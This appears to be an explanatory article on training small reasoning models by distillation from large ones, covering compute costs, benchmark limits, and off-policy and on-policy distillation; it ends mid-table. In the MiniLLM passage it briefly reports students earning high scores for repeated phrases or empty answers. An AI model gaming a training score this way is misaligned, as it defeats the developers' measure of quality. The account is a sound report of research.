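# Distillation and iterated amplification: how small models are trained to match large reasoning models, and where this stops working

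## What a reasoning model is and what it costs to run

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Such models do far better than earlier ones at mathematics, programming and science questions. They also cost far more to run, because the steps are often many times longer than the answer. Developers try to get the same ability more cheaply with two families of methods. In distillation, they train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In iterated amplification, they first get better answers from a model by using more computation on each one, through search, voting, or splitting the task into parts. They then train a model to give those answers directly, and repeat both steps.

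Researchers studying these methods want to know how to transfer capability from an expensive model or procedure to a cheap model, and whether there is a limit to what can be transferred. Advanced reasoning may require a minimum number of parameters or consecutive steps of computation. If it does, no training method will enable a model below that minimum to do it.

### Tokens, layers and training

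A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "3B" model has three billion of them. To produce one token, the computer passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

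A model has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass performs the same number of sequential steps whether the next token is "the" or the answer to an olympiad problem. A longer chain of thought lets the model perform more sequential steps before it answers, because each token it writes becomes input to later passes.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two current models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one with 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, the other with 43 layers and 284 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which means that many of their parameters sit in separate blocks called "experts", and the network selects six of these for each token. The larger model uses only 49 billion of its parameters on each token, and the smaller uses 13 billion. These are called the active parameters; in a dense model, every parameter is active.

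Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then refine it in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on selected examples, such as problems with written-out solutions, and makes those texts more probable. Reinforcement learning needs no written solutions. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. Scoring is easy to automate when a problem has a single numerical answer or when code must pass a set of tests, which is why so much work on reasoning models concerns mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1, which was trained this way, solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary model of the same size.

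The practice spread quickly. *Exstill* (2026) traces it from a 2022 finding that simply asking a model to write out its steps improves its answers, through OpenAI's o1 models of late 2024, to small models of 2026 that reason unless the user turns reasoning off. One of these small models has only 1.7 billion parameters.

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4B model answered 77.1% of questions correctly with its chain of thought and 53.0% with it switched off. It wrote 8,728 tokens per question with the chain and 1,943 without. The accuracy gap can be much wider on harder questions. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of both accuracy and output length that now includes models from 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at several levels of reasoning effort. With no reasoning effort, the model answered 26% of the questions correctly and wrote an average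 of 260 tokens. At the highest setting, it answered 90% correctly and wrote an average of 13,271 tokens, and the bill for 200 questions rose from $1.60 to $79.60.

### The cost of a token, and of an answer

A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. Each active parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition, which gives the standard rule:

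computation per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

A dense model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 billion operations per token. A mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-R1, needs 74 billion, about 12 times as many. If both models write 10,000 tokens to answer a question, the small one uses 60 trillion operations and the large one 740 trillion. But if the small model needs 120,000 tokens to answer the same question, it uses 720 trillion operations, nearly as many as the large model uses for 10,000 tokens.

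Sampling uses up a small model's savings just as fast. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to ask the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer. Twelve answers of 10,000 tokens from the 3B model also take 720 trillion operations. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared this kind of voting with seven methods, including some in which the model criticises and revises its own work, on models of 1.5B to 7B parameters. None did better than voting when using the same number of tokens. A score that depends on voting should be reported with the computation used for all the answers.

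Large models are also starting to need less compute per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 8 or 16 billion active parameters for a base model that performs about as well as the model released before it, which has 49 billion. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 16 times as much compute per token as a 3B model, while one with 8 billion needs less than three times as much. The small dense model still needs less memory, because a mixture-of-experts model has to store all of its parameters, including the inactive ones.

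The rule leaves out attention, the operation in which each layer compares the current token with the earlier ones. This matters for reasoning models because the work grows with the length of the text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for attention of 4 × layers × width × tokens so far, where width is the combined size of the vectors being compared. For a 3B model with 36 layers and a width of 2,048, a plausible shape, that is about 295,000 operations for every earlier token. After 20,000 tokens, attention takes about as many operations as the parameters do. A chain of 40,000 tokens, whose average position is 20,000, therefore takes roughly double the operations the rule gives. Some newer designs reduce this term, but with ordinary attention the correction is largest for the models that write the most text.

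Results from Du and colleagues show how much output length can change the order that model size alone would suggest. The table applies the short rule to five Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In the names, "A3B" means 3 billion active parameters, and the two models without such a suffix are dense.

| Model | Tokens per question | Operations per question (trillions) | Bill for 200 questions | Correct |
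|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 116,222 | 2,092 | $3.50 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 43,364 | 260 | $8.70 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 23,554 | 471 | $9.80 | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 26,178 | 890 | $12.30 | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55,329 | 2,988 | $35.40 | 52.0% |

The 9B model used more than twice the computation of the 397B model and answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly. This contrast is large, but it is probably sharper than it would be on an ordinary set of questions, because Du and colleagues picked questions on which models differ a great deal in output length.

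The 9B model did the second-largest amount of arithmetic but had the smallest bill. Its users paid about 15 cents per million tokens, while users of the 27B model paid about $3.20, which is 21 times the price for three times the parameters. Hardware may explain part of the difference. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, points out that a processor must read the parameters from memory as well as compute with them, and that many users' requests can share one reading. The time per token is set by whichever takes longer, the reading or the arithmetic. A provider with few simultaneous requests spreads each reading over fewer tokens, so its cost per token is well above the cost of the arithmetic alone. The rest of the difference is commercial pricing. Operation counts are therefore the better measure for comparing methods, though dollars are more useful for deciding what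 to buy.

A reasoning model with a lower listed price can cost more to run, because it may write more tokens. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and found that the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of pairwise comparisons. (A later version of the study, with more comparisons, puts it at about one in three.) On one contest problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the same correct answer in much the same way, but Gemini wrote 12,335 tokens and GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023. Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times more, even though its listed price was 4.5 times lower. Across the reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), the chain of thought made up a median of 94.7% of the cost.

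### What the benchmarks measure

Three tests recur in this literature. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each year's set has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA-Diamond has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and it draws much more on factual knowledge than AIME does. LiveCodeBench collects recent programming-contest problems and runs each submitted program against test cases.

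The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Evaluators estimate it by sampling k answers to each problem, taking the fraction that are correct, and averaging over the problems. DeepSeek used 64 samples per problem for AIME. Averaging over more samples makes the estimate steadier but doesn't help the model score higher, as majority voting can. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, had a pass@1 of 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, and a majority vote over its answers raised the score to 86.7%.

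With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and repeated sampling does not add any problems. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave the 2026 set once to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It solved all 30, but the 95% confidence interval still extended down to 88%. The answers to old problems may also be in the training data. In Moon's preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort correctly answered two problems from the 2025 contest in about 10 tokens each, too few for any reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest.

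### Four senses of "matching"

The claim that a small model matches a large one can mean that the small model gets the same benchmark scores, has the same output distribution, does equally well on new kinds of task, or reaches the same scores at a lower total cost. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Most announcements that a small model matches a large one rest on equal benchmark scores, which are the easiest kind of match to show. Equal scores on one benchmark don't guarantee equal scores on another. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 94.3 on the 2026 AIME for a dense 3B model, against 91.7 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of less than one problem. On GPQA-Diamond, the 3B model scores 70.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.9.

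Having the same output distribution is a much stricter condition, which requires the two models to give every possible next token the same probability after any text. A small model that met it exactly would match the large one in all the other senses too, but researchers can only measure approximate agreement on texts they have chosen. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) found that a 0.5B model reproduced 92 to 95% of the tokens in reference answers to mathematics and programming problems. Even at 95%, the small model fails to reproduce 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, and a single wrong step can spoil a derivation. Equal scores don't imply similar output either, since the same answer took 12,335 tokens in one case and 1,023 in another.

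Benchmarks are worst at showing how a model performs on new kinds of task, which is what most users would want to know. A new AIME exam has new problems, but they are of a familiar kind, and developers train their models on thousands like them. *Exstill* cites work in which models trained to reason on general tasks got worse at financial problems. A small model could match its teacher on every contest but do worse on a type of question new to both, and users couldn't tell this from the contest scores.

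Checking whether a model reaches the same score with less computation or money requires counting everything it wrote, including discarded samples and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues raise their AIME score to 97.1 by generating 32 solutions per problem, and 32 solutions from a 3B model take about two and a half times the computation of one equally long solution from a model with 37 billion active parameters. A model that writes more can still be less expensive to run. Du and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its highest effort and GPT-5.4 at medium effort had nearly the same accuracy, 82.5% and 82.0%. DeepSeek's model wrote 26 times as many tokens but cost about half as much, $4.70 against $9.50.

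Dividing the total bill by the number of correct answers combines accuracy and cost in one figure, but doesn't show which problems went unsolved. On Moon's 30 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got two wrong and cost 2.5 cents per correct answer, while Claude Fable 5 cost 21.6 cents per correct answer.

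## Training a small model on a large model's written solutions

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's outputs, not its parameters, so it can have fewer layers, a different design and a different vocabulary. In the oldest version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer. Small reasoning models mostly learn from text instead. Developers collect the teacher's written solutions, including the chains of thought, and train the student on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is off-policy distillation, meaning the student trains on text it did not write.

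### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil showed in 2006 that one small model can learn to reproduce the combined predictions of many models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method and gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The two approaches are similar in principle, as *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) points out, but the later one adds an adjustable setting called the temperature.

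A network first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's logits for three answers are 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the answers' probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, after rounding. At a temperature of 4, they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the unlikely answers now have probabilities large enough to affect training.

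The unlikely answers matter because they show how the teacher generalises. One handwritten 2 may have a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. Both images have the same label, and only the teacher's probabilities show which of them looks more like a 3. Hinton and colleagues therefore train the student at a high temperature, on teacher probabilities computed at the same temperature, and return the student to 1 afterwards. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is a weighted average of two terms:

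loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + w × (−log q_correct)

The first term compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q, both at temperature T. Reducing this term also reduces the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The second term uses the correct answer at temperature 1, and a fairly small weight w usually worked best. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal that a high temperature produces.

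In the three-answer example, the student starts by giving each answer a probability of one third. Training moves each logit in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target probability. If the target is the correct answer alone, the logits of both wrong answers fall equally. If the target is the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1, the third answer's logit falls about one and a half times as much as the second's. At a temperature of 4, it falls more than five times as much.

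Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 errors after normal training and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. In a speech-recognition experiment, a model with 85 million parameters classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly after training on all the data. With 3% of the data, it reached 44.5% when trained on the correct labels alone and 57.0% when trained on the probabilities of a model that had trained on all the data.

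Developers still train language models with this kind of loss. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) removed about half the layers of a 4B model and trained the remaining 2.7B parameters partly on the full model's probabilities for each next token.

### Learning from text alone

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a small translation model to match its teacher on whole sentences as well as on single words. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Applied to whole sentences, the loss becomes

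loss = −Σ_y p_teacher(y | x) × log p_student(y | x)

where x is the sentence to translate and the sum runs over every possible translation y. Nobody can compute that sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single translation ŷ, roughly the one the teacher considers most probable, which leaves

loss ≈ −log p_student(ŷ | x)

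This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's text in place of a human's. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) treats it as distillation over whole sentences at a temperature close to 0, where the most probable sentence gets all the weight.

The teacher's preferred English-to-German translation had on average only 1.3% of the total probability across all the translations it could have written, but training a student on these preferred translations still worked well. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, a student with 84 million parameters scored 14.7 after training on human translations, 15.4 when it also learned the teacher's word probabilities, and 18.9 after training on the teacher's sentences. The teacher, with 221 million parameters, scored 17.7 under the same conditions and 19.5 with a slower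 search for the best sentence.

Kim and Rush suggest that the small model does better because it doesn't use parameters to model all the other ways to translate a sentence. Their measurements fit this. The student gave its top translation 16.9% of its probability, compared with 0.9% for the student that learned from human translations. It came close to the teacher's score, but its perplexity on human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, which means it predicted them less well.

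For reasoning models, developers usually sample the teacher's solutions at random instead of looking for the most probable one. Averaged over enough samples, this gives the same result as the full sum. But a few hundred tokens into a solution, the text is unique, so the student trains on only one sampled token per position. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the software picks the second. If the student already gives that token a probability of 0.5, training raises it further, away from the teacher's 0.12. Correcting this would take many continuations from the same point, perhaps a thousand.

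Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, tested a partial remedy. They favored solutions with many sentences to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the student did. The method needs two probabilities per token, one from each model, instead of the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 mathematics solutions, it raised a 4B student's score on the 2025 AIME from 76.1 to 79.2. Doubling the number of randomly chosen solutions instead raised the score to 78.9.

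Training on text is also more practical, because owners of closed models rarely release full probabilities, and comparing probabilities token by token is difficult when teacher and student divide text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues, for example, used a teacher from OpenAI and a student from Alibaba, which have different vocabularies.

### DeepSeek-R1's six students

*DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and later published in *Nature*, made this the usual way to build small reasoning models. Yan and colleagues list more than a dozen open projects that repeated or extended the procedure.

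DeepSeek's training set had 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general subjects such as creative writing. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek sampled several solutions from an intermediate version of R1 and kept the correct ones that were readable and didn't mix languages. Producing the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, which cost $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, out of $294,000 for the whole project. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models on two or three passes through the set and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

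| Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32B student got 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% of R1's score on the other two tests. The intermediate version of R1 that wrote the solutions scored about 74 on AIME, so the student nearly matched its actual teacher. The student uses all of its 32 billion parameters for each token and R1 uses 37 billion, so the student saves mostly memory and little computation.

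The 7B and 1.5B students save far more computation but lose far more accuracy. The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model at the time, on AIME (28.9 to 9.3) but lost to it on GPQA-Diamond (33.8 to 49.9) and LiveCodeBench (16.9 to 32.9). When the 7B student answered each AIME problem 64 times, its most frequent answer was right on 83.3% of the problems, above R1's 79.8% for a single answer. But at equal length, those 64 answers take about 12 times as much computation as one answer from R1.

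A student's performance depends on its training before distillation as well as its size. In the table, the 70B Llama student did slightly worse at mathematics than the 32B Qwen student, and the 8B Llama student did worse than the 7B Qwen student, which started from a model specialised in mathematics.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32B model could have learned to reason without a teacher. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. With 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, the model made over five million attempts. It scored 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled model, and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, against 57.2. The gap on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, 55.0 against 62.1.

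This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation passes on an ability that a model already has, and DeepSeek first had to produce that model by running reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters. Training R1-Zero and R1 took about 142,000 GPU hours, which are shared across all the students later trained on R1's solutions. DeepSeek's researchers write that distillation is economical and effective, but that "advancing beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

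Later results do put reinforcement learning ahead, but as a second stage after distillation. *On-Policy Distillation*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, cites an experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team on an 8B model. The model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after off-policy distillation and 67.6% after a further 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. The Qwen team did not report how much computation the distillation stage used, so we can't tell from these scores how well the model would have done if those extra hours had been spent training on more teacher solutions. Thinking Machines estimates that they would have been enough to train on about 2 million prompts and bring a similar model to about 70%, roughly level with the reinforcement learning result.

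Reinforcement learning does worse without a distillation stage first. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a model distilled on fewer than 920 examples beat models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. DeepSeek's early experiments suggest a reason. Its researchers tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on another 7B model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The distilled 7B student reached 55.5%, though it started from a newer base.

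Reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that the model sometimes produces, and a small base model may produce very little of it. Distillation supplies examples of good reasoning that reinforcement learning can then build on. This sequence can also help people copy closed models without permission. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that some defences that seem to work right after distillation fail once the copier adds reinforcement learning.

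### How many solutions, and whose

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions by QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba, to measure how a student improves with more teacher solutions. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the AIME 2024 score rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts, gaining a little over four points per doubling. The score was 60% at 400,000 prompts. If the trend continued, reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, and 80% about 10 million.

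The 2 million figure is an extrapolation, and the line describes only one student and one teacher, so other 8B models can score higher. DeepSeek later distilled a newer version of R1 into an 8B Qwen3 model that scores 86%, but did not publish how many prompts it used.

Different teachers and starting models give very different results for the same amount of data. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, gave the same 1.89 million queries to three teachers and had each one retry each query until its answer passed an automatic check. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's answers. The table compares their results with those of other studies.

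| Student | Teacher | Samples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (intermediate version) | 805,000 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,890,000 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1,890,000 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AM-Thinking-v1 | 1,890,000 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | QwQ-32B | 400,000 | 60 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | gpt-oss-120b | 448,000 | 88.5 |

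With R1 as the teacher, training on more than twice as many samples did not improve the student, though the two sets contained different questions. Switching teachers while keeping the same questions changed the score by 13 points. The best teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, was also the smallest, with 32 billion parameters, the same number as the student. Tian and colleagues note that its solutions were the easiest of the three sets for another language model to predict, and that the student's loss on them was the lowest throughout training. Part of the gain also comes from the student writing more. AM-Thinking-v1's student used an average of 15,274 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 11,854 for R1's student.

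The last row is DASD-4B-Thinking, which Yan and colleagues released in January 2026. It beats R1's 32B student with an eighth of the parameters and about half the samples, and it also scores 68.4 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with the 32B student's 62.1. The number of samples can't explain this. The 4B model came from a newer generation and had already gone through Alibaba's instruction training, and its teacher, an open OpenAI model, was also newer than R1.

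Yan and colleagues also varied the temperature at which the teacher wrote its solutions. A low temperature gives similar, predictable solutions, and a higher one gives more varied solutions that are harder for the student to learn. Their student scored 78.9 on the 2025 AIME after training on 100,000 solutions written at a temperature of 1.0, and 81.3 after training on 50,000 written at 0.6 followed by 50,000 at 1.0. The difference is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, but the same schedule also helped with a second teacher.

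Hu and colleagues used only 920 examples, surprisingly few compared with these large sets. Their explanation is that distillation changes how the model approaches a problem. They counted words in the outputs and found that the distilled model used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions much more often than the base model or the models trained only by reinforcement learning. They link these words to the habits of trying several approaches and keeping track of progress. If the base model already knows the mathematics, a few hundred examples may be enough to teach it these habits. This fits the curve measured by Thinking Machines, where later gains require much more data than early ones. However, word counts are indirect evidence and don't prove that the habits cause the correct answers.

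### Does the student learn only the style?

Before reasoning models, researchers had good reason to doubt that imitation transfers ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

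The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the models did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. They also sounded more authoritative, and the crowd workers often missed their errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should improve the base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

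The results of R1's students are much harder to explain this way, because they were graded on correct answers to tests like AIME, where a confident tone doesn't help. The training also differed. DeepSeek used almost 30 times as many tokens, checked the reasoning answers, started from stronger base models, and trained on the full working instead of finished replies. No single experiment separates the effects of these four changes, so it would be wrong to credit the written reasoning alone.

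The 2023 results also showed that imitation worked when the training data concentrated on one kind of task. A 13B model answered 20% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on the broad mix of conversations lowered its score to 15%. Training instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers of the same type as the test raised it to 27%, close to ChatGPT's own 31%. Three quarters of DeepSeek's later samples came from contest mathematics and programming, which are also narrow compared with everything a chatbot does.

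The objection still holds for knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly helps it use what it has. A student that lacks a fact may learn to guess confidently by imitating the teacher. R1's 1.5B student fits this pattern. It gets three times GPT-4o's score on AIME but 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

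### Errors that build on each other

During off-policy distillation, the student learns to predict the next token of text the teacher wrote, but when it answers a question, it continues its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike any it was trained on, and is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Thinking Machines compare off-policy distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

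The problem should get worse as answers get longer. In a simple model, each token has a fixed chance ε of an error from which the student can't recover, so the chance of producing n tokens without such an error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, about 90% of 1,000-token answers avoid such an error, but only about 22% of 15,000-token answers do.

Yan and colleagues looked for the mismatch directly. They gave a distilled student the same problems it had trained on and let it write up to one and a half times the length of the teacher's solution. The student ran past this limit more often when the teacher's solution was longer, which shows that it wasn't following the teacher's solutions even on familiar problems. The test doesn't show how many correct answers the student loses, because a solution that runs long can still be correct.

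The scores suggest that most departures do little harm. The best student of Tian and colleagues solved 84.3% of the AIME problems with chains averaging about 15,000 tokens. In the simple model, that would require fewer than one fatal error in about 90,000 tokens. More plausibly, the student makes mistakes and often corrects them. Its training texts contain examples of this. In a sample solution that DeepSeek published from its training set, R1 reaches a formula, writes that it seems too simple, and rechecks the steps before continuing. Earlier imitation data consisted of finished answers and contained few such corrections.

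Such examples show the teacher recovering from its own mistakes, which may differ from the student's. Yan and colleagues therefore cut off the student's solutions at random points and had the teacher finish them. Adding 7,700 of these mixed solutions left the 2024 AIME score at 83.3 and raised the 2025 score from 74.2 to 74.8, a gain too small to mean much on 30 problems. When they trained only on the teacher's part of each mixed solution, the scores fell to 80.8 and 72.3. This experiment used very little data, and the teacher still wrote the ending of every solution. A more thorough approach has the student write whole solutions and the teacher score each token.

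## Having the teacher grade the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on solutions it wrote itself. The teacher scores every token by the probability it assigns to that token, given the text before it. The teacher also scores what the student writes after an early mistake, so the student trains on situations where its errors would otherwise compound. Thinking Machines compares this to a chess program that grades each of a beginner's moves from "blunder" to "brilliant".

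### One training step

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes several solutions to a problem, and the software records the probability the student gave to each token it picked.
2. The teacher processes each finished solution in a single forward pass. The student needed one pass per token to write the text, but now that the text exists, one pass gives the teacher's probabilities at every position.
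3. The software computes a score for each token.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable, in proportion to the size of the score.

The updated student then writes new solutions. The score of token yₜ in a solution to problem x is

scoreₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and picks it, while the teacher would give it 0.12. The score is log(0.12 / 0.5), or about −1.43, so training lowers the student's probability towards the teacher's. Off-policy training on a solution containing the same token would have raised the student's probability.

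The average score over all the tokens the student might pick at a position, with the sign reversed, is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σᵥ p_student(v) × log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and equals zero only when the two models agree exactly. Scoring one sampled token gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that this estimate trained a 1.5B student about as well as comparing the models on the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the one-token estimate often makes training unstable for DeepSeek's much larger models, so the researchers compute the full sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing that many probabilities for every position would take too much memory,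 so they store the output of the teacher's last layer and recompute the probabilities when needed.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a 4B student treated a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan as an arithmetic problem. The correct answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt. The 235B teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the reasoning before it. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole solution a single score, without showing where it went wrong.

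### Where the method came from

The idea is older than language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method for training a program to copy an expert. The program acts, the expert gives the right action for the situations the program reached, and the program trains on those labels. The researchers used DAgger to train programs to steer a car in a racing game and play Super Mario Bros.

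Two groups applied this method to language models in 2023. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, used a teacher with 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. Their method improved the students 2.1 times as much as older forms of distillation did at summarising, 1.7 times as much at translation and 1.9 times as much at arithmetic problems. They started with students that could already write adequate answers, because a teacher's scores are of little use when the student writes nonsense.

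In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained students with the reverse KL divergence and found that small students could get high scores for bad text, such as the same phrase repeated over and over. This is probably because a language model tends to expect a repetition to continue once it has started. Their method also added up the scores of later tokens, which favoured short answers and even empty ones. They fixed these problems by giving the teacher a 20% weight in choosing tokens during sampling and by correcting for length.

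Thinking Machines nevertheless call the reverse KL divergence "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But the teacher can also assign high probability to repeated phrases, so a low value doesn't guarantee useful text. Thinking Machines' version avoids the bias towards short answers by giving each token only its own score. They found no benefit in counting the scores of later tokens as well.

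### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The forward KL divergence swaps the two models in the formula:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

Ordinary distillation, including training on the teacher's written solutions, reduces this quantity. Both versions are zero for a perfect copy, but they rank imperfect copies differently. Suppose a problem has two good solution methods and a third that mixes them and fails. The teacher uses each good method 49% of the time. Student A has learned one good method, and student B spreads its attempts evenly across all three.

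| | Method 1 | Failed mixture | Method 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

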